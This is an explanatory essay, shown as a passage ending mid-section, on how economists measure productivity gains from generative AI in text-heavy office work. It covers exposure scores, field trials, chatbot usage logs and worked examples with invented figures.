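# Productivity gains from generative AI in text-heavy office work: what exposure scores and field studies show

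## What counts as a productivity gain in text work

Generative AI models are programs that produce new text, images or sound on request. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, office workers have used them to draft emails, shorten reports, write up meetings and answer customers, and economists have tried to measure how much working time this saves. Their figures range from about 40% of the time spent on a single writing task to about 2% of all working hours. Both can be right because they measure different things over different amounts of work, but neither measures what an employer or a client gains.

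A model of this kind starts as a neural network, a large web of adjustable numerical connections. In pre-training, developers run it over hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens (word-sized pieces of text) and adjust the connections so that it gets better at predicting the next token (*Who Put the I in AI?*, 2026). Post-training then adjusts it to give answers that people rate well; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes both stages. To draft an email, the model computes which tokens are likely to come next, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the message is complete. Summarising and rewriting work the same way, with the long document or the user's own draft placed before the request. Newer "reasoning" models generate intermediate steps before the answer, and office products add access to files and mailboxes. Next-token prediction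 does not in itself check dates or sums against the facts, so a fluent draft can contain errors in them.

Workers still do quite a lot themselves when they use a model to write. According to Microsoft's *Welcome to Copilot in Outlook*, a help page for the AI assistant in its email program, the user types what the message should convey, gets a draft, changes its length or tone, asks for another version if the first is poor, edits, and sends. The page also tells users to verify the output. Copilot can also turn the transcript of a video meeting into a summary with follow-up items, and the University of Oregon's *Microsoft Copilot Everyday Productivity Guide* suggests prompts for comparing two documents or making a message more concise. The office tasks considered here are of this kind: email, reports, minutes, records such as a doctor's note of a visit, and replies to clients. Programming is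 different because a programmer can run the code to see whether it works, and there is no equivalent test for a memo.

*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) lists the work left for the person using AI: specifying the objective, planning, selecting and combining outputs, and judging them. All of this takes time, and the productivity gain a study reports depends heavily on whether it counts that time.

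### One memo, four quantities

In an invented example, an office manager has to tell 20 colleagues about new rules for travel expenses. Without AI, the memo takes her 50 minutes. She spends 30 minutes settling what the rules are and finding the amounts, and 20 writing them up.

*Exposure* is the degree to which AI could make a job's tasks much faster at equal quality. Researchers can judge it from a task description and a written rubric, before anyone uses AI for the task. Writing a memo, for example, is just as exposed in a firm that bans AI tools as in one that allows them. We can't infer from exposure whether a manager uses AI or will keep her job.

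*Time saving* is the reduction in time spent on a task, as a share of the time it took without AI. The model writes the sentences in seconds, but she still has to supply the rules and the amounts, so the task takes about 30 minutes instead of 50, a saving of 40%.

*Net saving* is the time saved after subtracting prompting, checking and editing. The writer spends three minutes on the prompt, five minutes of *checking time* comparing the amounts with the finance department's sheet, and two minutes cutting an unwanted paragraph. This takes up ten of the 20 minutes saved, leaving a net saving of ten minutes, or 20% of the original 50. Net saving can also be negative. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) gives learning costs, prompting overhead and friction in coordinating with others as likely reasons why some users report longer hours with AI. Published "time savings" often fall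 between the saving before these deductions and the net saving. An experimenter who times participants from the start of a task to its submission has already counted their prompting and any checking they chose to do, so subtracting that time again would be a mistake.

*Realised gain* is the increase in the organisation's useful output per hour, after subtracting any losses to colleagues, readers and clients. If the AI memo is a little longer than hers would have been, and each of the 20 colleagues needs an extra half minute to read it, they lose ten minutes in total, which cancels the gain. One wrong amount in the memo would lead to a net loss, because people would file wrong claims and the finance department would have to correct them.

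Even when a memo has no such drawbacks, the firm gains only if the manager uses the ten minutes she saved for other work. *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, notes that workers whose employers do not know about the time saved may take it as leisure on the job, "which would increase welfare but not productivity". The value of the output can also fall. The economist Serdar Ozkan told Fortune (2026) that things AI makes more abundant will probably become less valuable. Polished memos may well be among them.

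Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses two imaginary analysts to show how time saved can differ from realised gain. Each uses AI to write a brief with figures from three companies' filings, which takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft, leaves the errors in and finishes in six minutes. On what Lijo calls the stopwatch view, the careless analyst has saved 28 minutes more. On the ledger view, it is too early to tell who has saved more, because the time someone will spend dealing with the two wrong figures also counts.

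Time saved can be weighed against added errors by dividing the minutes saved per task by the extra errors per task that the writer misses. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three more errors per hundred tasks, it breaks even at 18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes per error. It therefore saves time overall if those errors take less than ten hours each to fix, on average. A clumsy phrase in meeting notes easily meets that condition, but a wrong dose in a patient's record may not.

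Lijo also models how much checking is worth doing. In the model, the chance of missing an error falls exponentially with the time spent checking. Suppose finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it loses 600 minutes. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%, of drafts are wrong. Above that threshold, the best checking time is 5 × ln(*q* ÷ 0.0085) minutes, where *q* is the share of drafts with an error. This is about 12 minutes if one draft in ten is wrong and about nine if one in twenty is. Halving the error rate reduces the checking time by roughly three and a half minutes, as long as checking is still worthwhile at the lower rate. So a much more accurate model may improve the net saving by less than its test scores suggest. The model assumes at most one error per draft and a worker who knows the error rate, which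 real workers rarely do. A worker who overrates the tool checks too little, so they appear faster but miss more errors.

### From one task to the working week

A saving on one task turns into a saving on the week by multiplication:

*weekly saving = hours of text work × share done with AI × net saving per assisted hour*

The hours here are those each task took before AI. Suppose an employee works 40 hours a week and spends ten of them drafting. If she uses AI for half of the drafting and it cuts the time for that half by 40%, she saves 10 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 2 hours, or 5% of her week. If checking the output uses up half of that saving, she saves one hour, or 2.5%. The 40% is roughly what a 2023 laboratory experiment on professional writing measured; the other inputs are invented for illustration.

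Most of the fall from 40% to 2.5% happens because drafting takes up a quarter of the week and AI is used for half of that drafting, not because of checking. A tool that did all her drafting instantly and without error could save at most 25% of this week, because the other 30 hours would not change. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. It also applies within a single task. As long as the manager needs 30 minutes to establish the facts for the expenses memo, no model could save more than 40% of the time the memo takes.

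Published figures appear to disagree partly because some report time saved and others report output per hour. If a tool cuts the time for a task by 40%, an hour's work takes 36 minutes, and output per hour on that task rises by 67% (1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.67). The two measures are close when the savings are small. A 5% time saving raises output per hour by about 5.3%.

Hours assisted by AI are also different from hours saved. The St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog plots three series: the share of workers who used generative AI for work in the past week, the share of work hours with AI assistance, and the share of hours saved. Leaving checking time aside, suppose the employee in the example goes home two hours early. She counts as a user, she spent three of her 38 hours working with AI (7.9%), and she saved two hours (5.3% of the hours she worked). If four in ten of the firm's staff work as she does and the rest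 don't use AI, the average saving across the firm is about 2% of the original week, or 1% after subtracting checking time.

### Where the numbers come from

In a laboratory experiment, researchers give every participant the same task, let a random half use AI, time both groups and have graders score the results. This design gives the cleanest comparison of speed and quality on one piece of writing. But the researchers choose the task, and Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* that participants concentrate on that single task with a tool well suited to it, while workers must find out for themselves which parts of their job benefit. Participants also rarely have a client who will act on the text, so they probably have less reason to check it carefully than they would at work.

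A randomised field trial uses random assignment in real workplaces. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* describes three versions, in which evaluators randomise who gets access to a tool, when they get it, or who receives encouragement and training to use a tool that everybody has. Because the groups are formed by chance, a later difference between them is good evidence of an effect. However, a trial provides evidence only about the conditions under which it ran. In the Copilot trial that Dillon and colleagues analysed, each firm could buy at most 300 licences, so the trial gives little information about firms where everyone has the tool and reorganises their work around it.

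After randomly assigning the tool, researchers can measure what happens next with telemetry, meaning automatic software records of what users do and when, without the content of their work. Dillon and colleagues measured time on email in sessions, which start when a worker opens a message and end after roughly 15 minutes without opening another. Such records do not depend on memory and cover thousands of people for months. But researchers cannot tell from them whether the emails were good, or whether an hour no longer spent on email was saved or moved to the telephone or another program.

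Self-report surveys reach workers in every kind of firm and can ask directly about time savings. The St. Louis Fed survey reminded respondents how many hours they had worked in the previous week, then asked how many more hours the same work would have taken without generative AI. The answers are estimates of a hypothetical week, and they are sensitive to the questionnaire's design. The bank later revised its 2024 results because it had changed the order of the questions. Respondents can also hardly know how much extra time others spent reading their longer memos.

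Administrative records, such as payroll and tax data, contain hours and earnings for whole workforces and do not rely on anyone's recollection. They are useful for detecting large effects on jobs and pay. They do not show when a salaried employee finishes her reports faster and spends the saved time on other work or a break.

### Reading the estimates

Many people who get a new tool never use it, so researchers have to choose whose average to report. In a hypothetical trial, researchers randomly give 100 of 200 workers an AI email assistant and record the average weekly hours spent on email before and after.

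| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered the tool | 11.0 | 10.0 | −1.0 |
| Not offered | 10.5 | 10.0 | −0.5 |

*Difference-in-differences* compares the change over time in one group with the change in the other. Both groups end at ten hours per week, but the workers with the offer started half an hour higher, so the estimated saving is half an hour per week: −1.0 − (−0.5) = −0.5. Comparing only the final hours would miss this effect. The method assumes that both groups would have changed alike without the tool, which a lottery makes plausible. Without a lottery, researchers need a convincing comparison group. When New Jersey raised its minimum wage, for example, David Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food employment there with that in neighbouring eastern Pennsylvania, as the Nobel Prize's *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021) recounts.

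That half hour is also the *intent-to-treat estimate*, the average effect of offering people the tool, whether or not they use it. *Data analysis*, a guide from J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, notes that this estimate resembles what will happen if an organisation rolls a programme out. It is therefore the relevant figure for a manager deciding whether to buy licences for everyone.

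Now suppose that only 50 of the 100 workers offered the assistant use it, and nobody in the other group does. If the 50 who ignore it save no time, the whole effect comes from the users, and the *effect on users* is 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1 hour a week. Economists call this the local average treatment effect. If ten workers in the other group had got the tool anyway, the offer would have raised use by only 40 percentage points, and the same half hour would imply an effect of 0.5 ÷ 0.4 = 1.25 hours. The estimate applies only to people who use the tool because of the offer, not to those who would refuse it or those who would get it without the offer.

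The division also requires that the offer has no effect on people who don't take it up, and I expect this requirement to be a problem in office trials.

Dillon and colleagues count workers as users if they used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. This classes occasional users as non-users, and the calculation attributes the time they save to regular users. If the 50 non-users in the invented trial were in fact light users who each saved 12 minutes a week, the regular users would have saved 0.8 hours a week each, and the estimate of one hour would be a quarter too high.

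A measured gain also depends on which tools the comparison group uses. Dillon and colleagues note that workers in both of their groups may have used other AI tools, such as ChatGPT. A trial like that measures what Copilot adds to the AI tools workers already have, which may be less than what AI adds for workers who had none. As AI use spreads, fewer workplaces can supply a comparison group that writes without AI.

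## Exposure scores based on judgments about tasks

The most widely used exposure scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which estimated how much American work a language model could speed up. *Science* published a version of the paper in 2024. The scores have since appeared in government reports, think-tank briefs and US Senate proposals, according to Cohere (2026), an AI company whose research lab is critical of how people use the scores.

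### How raters label a task

The tasks come from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and the tasks each involves. The version used in 2023 had 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks. A rater reads a task and imagines a worker of average skill who has a laptop and the best OpenAI model available at the time. The model handles only text, accepts up to 2,000 words of input, and has no information from the past year except what the worker pastes in. The rater then assigns the task to one of four classes.

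| Class | When it applies | Examples from the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | The model cannot halve the time at equal quality | Repairing equipment; in-person demonstrations |
| E1 | The model alone, in a chat window, can halve the time | Editing text; summarising a medium-length document |
| E2 | The model alone may not, but software built on it could | Searching an organisation's files; suggesting live replies to customers |
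| E3 | The model could if it also handled images | Reading text from PDFs |

Eloundou and colleagues merge E3 with E2 in all their calculations. They consider quality equal if a third party, usually the recipient, "would not notice or care about LLM [large language model] assistance". They call the 50% threshold somewhat arbitrary and set it high because they expected real savings to be smaller than the raters' estimates.

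The threshold makes the labels coarse. A task on which AI saves 95% of the time gets the same label as one on which it saves 50%. The travel-expenses memo in the earlier example would not be labeled E1, because the model saved only 40% of the manager's time. It would be labeled E2 if the rater imagined software that also looked up the amounts in the finance department's files.

Both people and GPT-4 rated exposure. The researchers labelled activities that clearly need physical work, and contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI labelled most of the rest. The human raters mostly rated 2,087 broader "work activities" that several occupations can share, usually without knowing which occupation they were rating. One such activity, executing sales or other financial transactions, covers both a casino cashier handling money in person and an online merchant emailing a confirmation. GPT-4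 rated every task together with its occupation, using a slightly reworded rubric.

GPT-4 and the human raters agreed on about 66% of labels when choosing among E0, E1 and E2. They agreed 81% of the time on whether a task was E1, but the correlation between their answers was only 0.22. Agreement can be high despite a low correlation because E1 is rare. Two raters who each gave that label to a random 15% of tasks would agree about 75% of the time, mostly on tasks that neither had labeled E1.

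### From tasks to a job's score

The main score, which Eloundou and colleagues call β (beta), gives an E1 task full credit, an E2 task half credit and an E0 task none. They chose half credit because E2 tasks need further investment in software before anyone saves time. O\*NET marks some tasks as core to an occupation and others as supplemental, and core tasks count double:

*β = (weight of E1 tasks + ½ × weight of E2 tasks) ÷ weight of all tasks*

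Here is the calculation for an invented secretary with five tasks. The tasks and labels are illustrative; a real O\*NET entry is longer.

| Task | Status | Class | Credit | Weight | Credit × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft routine letters | Core | E1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Proofread reports | Core | E1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Answer questions from the firm's files | Core | E2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Receive visitors | Core | E0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
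| Book travel | Supplemental | E2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | | | | 9 | 5.5 |

The secretary's score is 5.5 ÷ 9 = 0.61. Eloundou and colleagues also report a lower bound, α (alpha), which gives E2 tasks no credit, and an upper bound, ζ (zeta), which gives them full credit. Her lower bound is 4 ÷ 9 = 0.44 and her upper bound is 7 ÷ 9 = 0.78.

These weights don't measure hours. Suppose she spends half her week receiving visitors, 20% on letters and reports, 20% on the files and 10% on travel. Weighted by time, her score drops to 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.35. If AI exactly halved the time she spends on letters and reports, it would save her 10% of her week, far below the score of 0.61.

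The 2023 paper's headline result was that about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% in occupations with at least half exposed. Both figures use β, which gives E2 tasks half credit, so an occupation made up entirely of E2 tasks also counts as half exposed. In the human ratings, the share of workers in occupations with more than half of their tasks exposed ranged from 3% with E1 tasks alone to 49% with full credit for E2. The paper made no prediction about when, or whether, employers would adopt the tools.

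### Where clerical and writing jobs rank

Text-heavy jobs score near the top. The five occupations with the highest β from human raters included writers and authors (82.5%), interpreters and translators (82.4%) and public relations specialists (80.6%). The top five from GPT-4's ratings included proofreaders (95.5%) and correspondence clerks (95.2%), who write replies to letters. Across occupations, the scores rose with the importance of writing skills and fell with the importance of science and critical thinking.

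The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, has its own worldwide index. For the 2025 edition, described in *Generative AI and Jobs*, Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) asked 1,640 employed people in Poland how far generative AI could automate tasks in their own occupational group, covering 2,861 tasks in total. Experts reviewed a sample of the answers, and a language model given the adjusted scores as examples then scored the 3,265 tasks in the international classification of occupations. Automating a task is a stricter criterion than halving the time a person needs for it, so a score of 0.6 on this index doesn't mean the same as a β of 0.6.

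Gmyrek and colleagues sort exposed occupations into four gradients by their average task score and how much the scores vary within the job. An occupation is in the highest gradient if its average is at least 0.6 and its average minus one standard deviation is at least 0.5. The second condition excludes jobs that mix very exposed tasks with unexposed ones. Thirteen occupations qualify, most of them clerical, including data entry clerks, typists and word processing operators, bookkeeping clerks and general office clerks. They account for 3.3% of world employment. In high-income countries, they account for 9.6% of women's employment and 3.5% of men's.

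About one in four workers worldwide has an occupation in one of the four exposure gradients. UN News reported this figure under the headline *AI threatens one in four jobs* (2025). Gmyrek and colleagues describe the figure as an upper limit on the employment that full adoption could affect, and expect most of these jobs to change rather than disappear.

Clerical jobs still had the highest exposure scores in 2025, but their average scores had fallen since the 2023 edition. In 2023 the ILO scored some tasks, such as taking meeting notes and scheduling appointments, as high as 0.9. After people had used the tools for two years, Gmyrek and colleagues judged this too optimistic, because many of these tasks still take substantial human effort. The models had improved a lot by then, so the correction reflected a revised view of what the tasks involve. Scores for web developers and for financial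 and database specialists went up.

A newer index uses a different criterion but gives similar results. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) had models rate how feasible it would be to train an AI system on each task by reinforcement learning, in which the system practises and receives a score for each attempt. Data entry keyers, proofreaders and payroll clerks ranked highest. Their work is fully digital and follows rules, and its results are easy to check.

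### The same rubric with newer raters

GPT-4's labels are now more than three years old. An obvious way to update them is to give the same rubric to a newer model. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, did this with ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. On identical tasks, mean exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51, a factor of 3.6, and agreement on the labels was as low as 57%. *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, an article from Yin's employer, Northwestern University, reports that one model rated 3% of occupations as high risk and another rated 51% that way. Claude rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini rated them much lower.

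The 57% agreement rate is not far below the rate in 2023, when GPT-4 and human raters agreed on about 66% of labels. The disagreements in 2023 largely cancelled out, so the mean scores were close, at 0.34 for GPT-4 and 0.30 for the human raters. The newer models' disagreements are mostly in one direction, however, which shifts the average.

Part of the reason may be the boundary between E1 and E2. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) compares four models' labels and finds that Claude 4.5 labels most tool-dependent tasks E1, while ChatGPT-5 is more balanced across the classes. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi report in *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) that GPT-4 labeled 13.5% of tasks E1 and 41.4% E2 or E3. With half credit for the second group, the mean is 0.135 + 0.207 = 0.34. The mean would be 0.55 if a rater moved that whole group to E1,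 and about 0.14 if a rater moved it to E0. Disagreement about this group alone could therefore produce a spread as wide as the one Yin and colleagues found. This doesn't prove that these tasks caused the spread, but a rater in 2026 has good reason to move some of them to E1, because ordinary office assistants can now search a firm's files, which needed extra software in 2023.

The unstable scores matter most when economists use them to estimate effects on employment. Yin and colleagues used difference-in-differences, which compares changes in outcomes between more and less exposed jobs. Suppose employment grows by two percentage points less in occupation A than in occupation B. If one model scores the two occupations 0.7 and 0.2, the estimate is four points less growth per unit of exposure. If another model scores them 0.4 and 0.2, it is ten points less. Both estimates describe the same two-point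 gap, and a reader who knows the scale can convert between them.

Yin and colleagues found that the size of the estimate for individual workers varied 2.4-fold with the choice of model, which a change of scale could partly explain. At the county level, changing the model turned a statistically significant negative estimate into an insignificant positive one. A uniform change of scale can't reverse the sign, so the models must disagree about how exposed counties are relative to one another. Random rating errors would on average pull the estimate towards zero, but errors that depend on the type of job can push it in either direction.

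In IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), Yin says that exposure predicted employment gains under one model. This is stronger than the working paper's summary supports, because a positive but statistically insignificant estimate is compatible with no effect. Some findings based on exposure scores do hold when the measure changes. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026), a Stanford study of payroll data, links AI exposure to weaker employment among early-career workers across alternative exposure measures. The patterns weaken when the researchers control for education, and they present them as descriptive rather than causal.

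### Credit for software that nobody has built

Mouchel and colleagues at MIT built a new index in 2026 and varied its design choices to see how they affected who counted as exposed. Seven openly available models rated 18,796 O\*NET tasks under an updated rubric, in which the imagined system can browse the web and work in the employee's office programs. E2 applies only when a task would need further software, deeper integration with the firm's systems or access to internal data. Each model also received news and research passages and facts about the workplace. It had to split each task into two to five parts and label the whole task by the part that takes most of the time.

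Under these rules, six of the seven models gave E1 to more tasks than GPT-4 had. They gave E2 or E3 to far fewer, between 12% and 24% of tasks, compared with GPT-4's 41.4%. The two sets of ratings therefore differ mainly in how they treat possible future software. How much that difference matters depends on the weight given to E2 tasks, which Eloundou and colleagues had set at one half. Mouchel and colleagues, who call this weight δ (delta), recalculated the number of US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5.

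| Credit for E2 and E3 tasks (δ) | GPT-4's 2023 labels | MIT index | MIT index, fitted to usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 13.9 million | 8.6 million |
| 0.25 | 10.5 million | 23.9 million | 16.8 million |
| 0.5 | 36.2 million | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |
| 0.75 | 61.5 million | 46.0 million | 38.0 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 48.7 million | 45.0 million |

The last column shows a version that weights the seven models to match records of what people use the chatbot Claude for. Both MIT versions produce a higher count of exposed workers than the 2023 labels when unbuilt software gets no credit, and a far lower count when it gets full credit. The count from GPT-4's labels rises more than thirteenfold from the top row to the bottom, although every judgment about a task stays the same. The invented secretary's score, for example, is (4 + 3δ) ÷ 9, which passes 0.5 once δ exceeds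 one sixth, so she is exposed in every row except the first.

Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle the right value of δ, because it expresses how much unrealised potential should count today. That seems right for software that does not exist, but whether a given tool exists is a matter of fact, and the 2026 rubric now counts web browsing and standard office programs as existing tools. A δ near zero suits someone estimating what an office could gain this year with the tools it has, while someone planning training over ten years has reason to set it higher.

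When Mouchel and colleagues removed the background passages, the workplace facts and the requirement to split up tasks, the count at δ = 0.5 rose from 39.0 to 69.0 million workers. Requiring models to consider what takes up workers' time sharply changes the scores of some text-heavy jobs. In the version fitted to usage, paralegals rise from 0.53 to 0.86 and market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89. Court reporters, whose whole product is text, fall from 0.96 to 0.21 because they have to produce it live. Office and administrative support is among the groups whose scores fall furthest below the 2023 scores.

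The method tends to miss writing that forms a small part of other work. Of the 1,288 tasks in the sample that people are known to use Claude for, the fitted index rates 304 as E0. Most of these include some drafting or record-keeping in a job where time mainly goes to other work. A low score therefore doesn't rule out a useful saving on the paperwork. The index also has no external human check, and its ratings of what larger models can do come from fairly small ones.

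### Letters that are more than a task

All of these indices are based on the assumption that a job is a bundle of tasks that raters can judge one at a time. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged this as a weakness. Workers may need skills that no task list contains, and some tasks depend on others coming first. They wrote that their analysis "would largely be invalidated" if the breakdown does not represent how people work.

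Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Exposure Scores*, a critique from Cohere's research lab, that lists of tasks leave out what connects the tasks, such as judgment, trust and knowledge that workers cannot fully put into words. They add that the 2023 scores describe one generation of models and one country's jobs, and that these limits compound as analysts apply the scores to later years and other countries. O\*NET, for instance, has no separate category for the data workers who help train AI systems.

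The objection is especially strong for correspondence. Writing to an employee about a rejected promotion and confirming a delivery date both count as "prepare correspondence" on a task list. But a manager may work out what to say about the promotion by writing the letter, and she will need to remember what it said when the employee comes to talk. The letter is also part of their working relationship, and the employee may care who wrote it.

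The rubric can account for that last point. If the recipient would notice and mind the model's help, the quality is not equal and the task is E0. But raters give one label to all the correspondence in a job, so they can't apply the test to each letter. Eloundou and colleagues found that people and GPT-4 tended to have trouble with such cases, where a norm calls for human judgment or empathy, or where several people would have to change their habits.

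Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink partly fix this by telling their models to take the occupation into account. "Draft written correspondence" then gets a different rating for a legal secretary, who works from templates, than for a chief executive, whose letters carry high stakes. But the chief executive's thank-you notes and her letters about redundancies still share one score.

I think the objection matters rather little for a typist or a correspondence clerk, whose job consists largely of producing text that someone else has specified. It is serious for a manager, and more so when someone multiplies the exposure score by an hourly saving, because this assumes that removing the drafting from her week wouldn't affect the rest of her work.

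### A rough ranking

The argument for keeping the scores is that few alternatives have the same coverage. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers* calls them conjecture rather than measurement, but also useful approximations while detailed data on how workers and firms use AI are missing. Yin also says in her opinion piece that researchers should keep using them, with a range of estimates instead of a single number. The argument is strongest when the scores are used only to rank jobs.

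Much of the evidence suggests that different sets of exposure ratings put tasks and occupations in a similar order. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) compares eight models and finds that they agree only moderately on the level of exposure but tend to agree on which tasks are more exposed than others. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink repeated their ratings with two other models, the occupation scores correlated at about 0.97 with the originals. They used eight ten-point scales and a separate test for physical work, which probably produces steadier results than a choice among three or four classes. In *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), fourteen models rated Chinese job advertisements, and their occupation scores correlate at 0.73 to 0.77 with those of Eloundou and colleagues.

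Exposure scores from different sources can disagree. Northwestern's article reports that the rankings from the models Yin and colleagues tested barely correlate, and the occupation scores in the *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) correlate at only 0.41 with GPT-4's. Human ratings are not a firm standard for settling these disagreements either. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of models as judges of occupational AI, splits its human raters into random halves and finds that the halves' average ratings correlate at just 0.05 across 237 occupations. Estimated reliability is 0.09 for single occupations and 0.73 for broad job families, so these human ratings can support statements about office work as a whole much better than statements about one kind of clerk.

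Lund and colleagues, drawing on the results of Yin and her co-authors, report that ratings are stable for purely physical and purely linguistic work and diverge most for supervisors and for jobs that combine thinking with physical tasks. This fits the rubric, since a rater can easily rate a stonemason or a proofreader but has to guess how much of a supervisor's job a model can do. Stable ratings can still be wrong. GPT-4 and the human raters could agree on a high score for court reporters without accounting for the fact that court reporters work live, and models trained on similar text may share such errors.

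A high rank may also have little to do with AI in particular. Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, argues that GPT-4's scores largely measure how much of a job is cognitive work. If so, two indices can agree closely because both separate office jobs from manual ones. That distinction is enough for comparing an accounts office with a construction crew, but it helps much less in choosing which of two office teams should get an AI writing tool first. The difference between those teams may be how many of their letters a template could cover.

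## From chat logs and exposure scores to productivity estimates

Company records of how people use AI models offer a check on raters' judgments. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), in *Working with AI*, used a language model to match 200,000 anonymised conversations with the company's Bing Copilot chatbot to the work activities in O\*NET. They recorded the user's goal separately from the chatbot's action. If someone asks how to print a document, the user's goal is to operate office equipment, while the chatbot's action is to teach someone to operate it. Users most often wanted help with gathering information and with writing. An occupation's score depends on how many of its activities appear in the conversations, how often the chatbot completes them, and how much of each activity it can handle.

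### Observed exposure

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a measure called observed exposure in March 2026. Its economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory combined work-related conversations on the Claude.ai website with traffic from the API, the interface through which firms' own software sends requests to the model. Mouchel and colleagues write out the formula for a single task, which in words is:

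*task score = [at least 100 work-related uses] × [2023 score of at least 0.5] × α*

Each bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The usage threshold of 100 is about 0.0025% of the traffic in the sample. The feasibility filter comes from Eloundou and colleagues and removes every task they rated E0. The automation factor α is 1 when users hand over the whole task and 0.5 when they work through it with Claude. It is a different quantity from the lower bound in the 2023 paper, which is also called α. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes.

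The invented secretary from the previous section might score as follows. The numbers of uses and the values of α are also invented.

| Task | Share of time | Uses | 2023 class | α | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and reports | 20% | 400 | E1 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Questions from the firm's files | 20% | 60 | E2 | 0.5 | 0 (too few uses) |
| Receiving visitors | 50% | 150 | E0 | 0.5 | 0 (filtered out) |
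| Booking travel | 10% | 200 | E2 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Total | 100% | | | | 0.20 |

Her observed exposure is 0.20, compared with 0.35 when the 2023 scores are weighted by time. Neither figure measures time saved. Massenkoff and McCrory designed observed exposure to track the risk of displacement, so redrafting a report with Claude counts half as much as delegating it to Claude, even if redrafting saves the secretary an hour and delegating saves ten minutes.

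Among real occupations, computer programmers score highest at 75%. Customer service representatives come second, and data entry keyers score 67%. About 30% of US workers are in occupations that score zero. In computer and mathematical jobs as a whole, Claude covers 33% of tasks, compared with a potential 94% based on the 2023 scores.

The feasibility filter makes observed exposure partly circular as a test of the 2023 scores. In the table, 150 people used Claude for something to do with receiving visitors, but the task still scores zero because raters in 2023 thought a language model couldn't halve the time it takes. More use wouldn't change that score. Mouchel and colleagues' results indicate how much this matters. If we draw one task with a positive usage score and one without, the 2023 score ranks the first higher about 77% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing.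 If both tasks pass the filter, the figure drops to 54%. Among feasible tasks, the 2023 scores therefore barely predict which ones people bring to Claude.

The agreement between the two measures is at least partly real. Before any filtering, tasks with a 2023 score of zero account for only 3% of Claude use, although GPT-4 gave that score to about 45% of all tasks. The raters were mostly right about which tasks people would not use a chatbot for. Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that the scores reflect the models of early 2023 and could be updated.

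### Whose conversations are in the logs

A low usage score can also mean that the people in a job use a different product. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) reports that computer and mathematical occupations account for 3.4% of US employment, but 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of its enterprise traffic. Food preparation workers hold 8.8% of jobs but account for 0.7% of conversations.

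Yin and Ogut took one study design, which relates exposure to employment after 2022, and changed only the platform data behind the exposure score. The estimated effect varied by a factor of 1.9 across ten versions. Switching from Claude's consumer conversations to its enterprise traffic reversed the sign. When they reweighted the data to match the occupations of the workforce, the estimate based on Claude shrank by 93% and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The estimate based on Microsoft Copilot, whose users more closely match the workforce, shrank by 42%. Reweighting can't correct for which tasks people within a job bring to a chatbot, because no representative survey records that in enough detail.

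In the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) notes that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, because more work now happens in long sessions where Claude acts on its own. A typical blog post takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth in Claude's chat and office products, but only one human prompt in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. Office text remains a large part of the total. Among work conversations in the chat and office products, 20% mainly produce a document or report, 7% an email draft, and 6% an analysis or summary.

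For the same edition, Anthropic asked roughly 9,700 regular users what share of their work AI could do entirely on its own. Their answers typically fell between the observed exposure of their occupation and the higher 2023 scores. The respondents chose to use Claude and to answer a survey about it, so they probably gave higher estimates than the average worker would. Still, their answers suggest that the logs miss some of what AI can already do.

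### Minutes saved by a simulated worker

Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, estimate exposure by having a language model play a worker whom a labour economist interviews about one task, instead of using a rubric or usage data. The simulated worker gets a job title, an employer and a number of years of experience. It describes the task in detail and breaks it into steps, giving the minutes each takes without AI. It then sees a realistic request to a chatbot and the chatbot's actual answer, and estimates how many minutes a tool of that quality would save on each step. Another model call removes steps that belong to other tasks. Wan and colleagues run the interview three times for each task and take the median saving.

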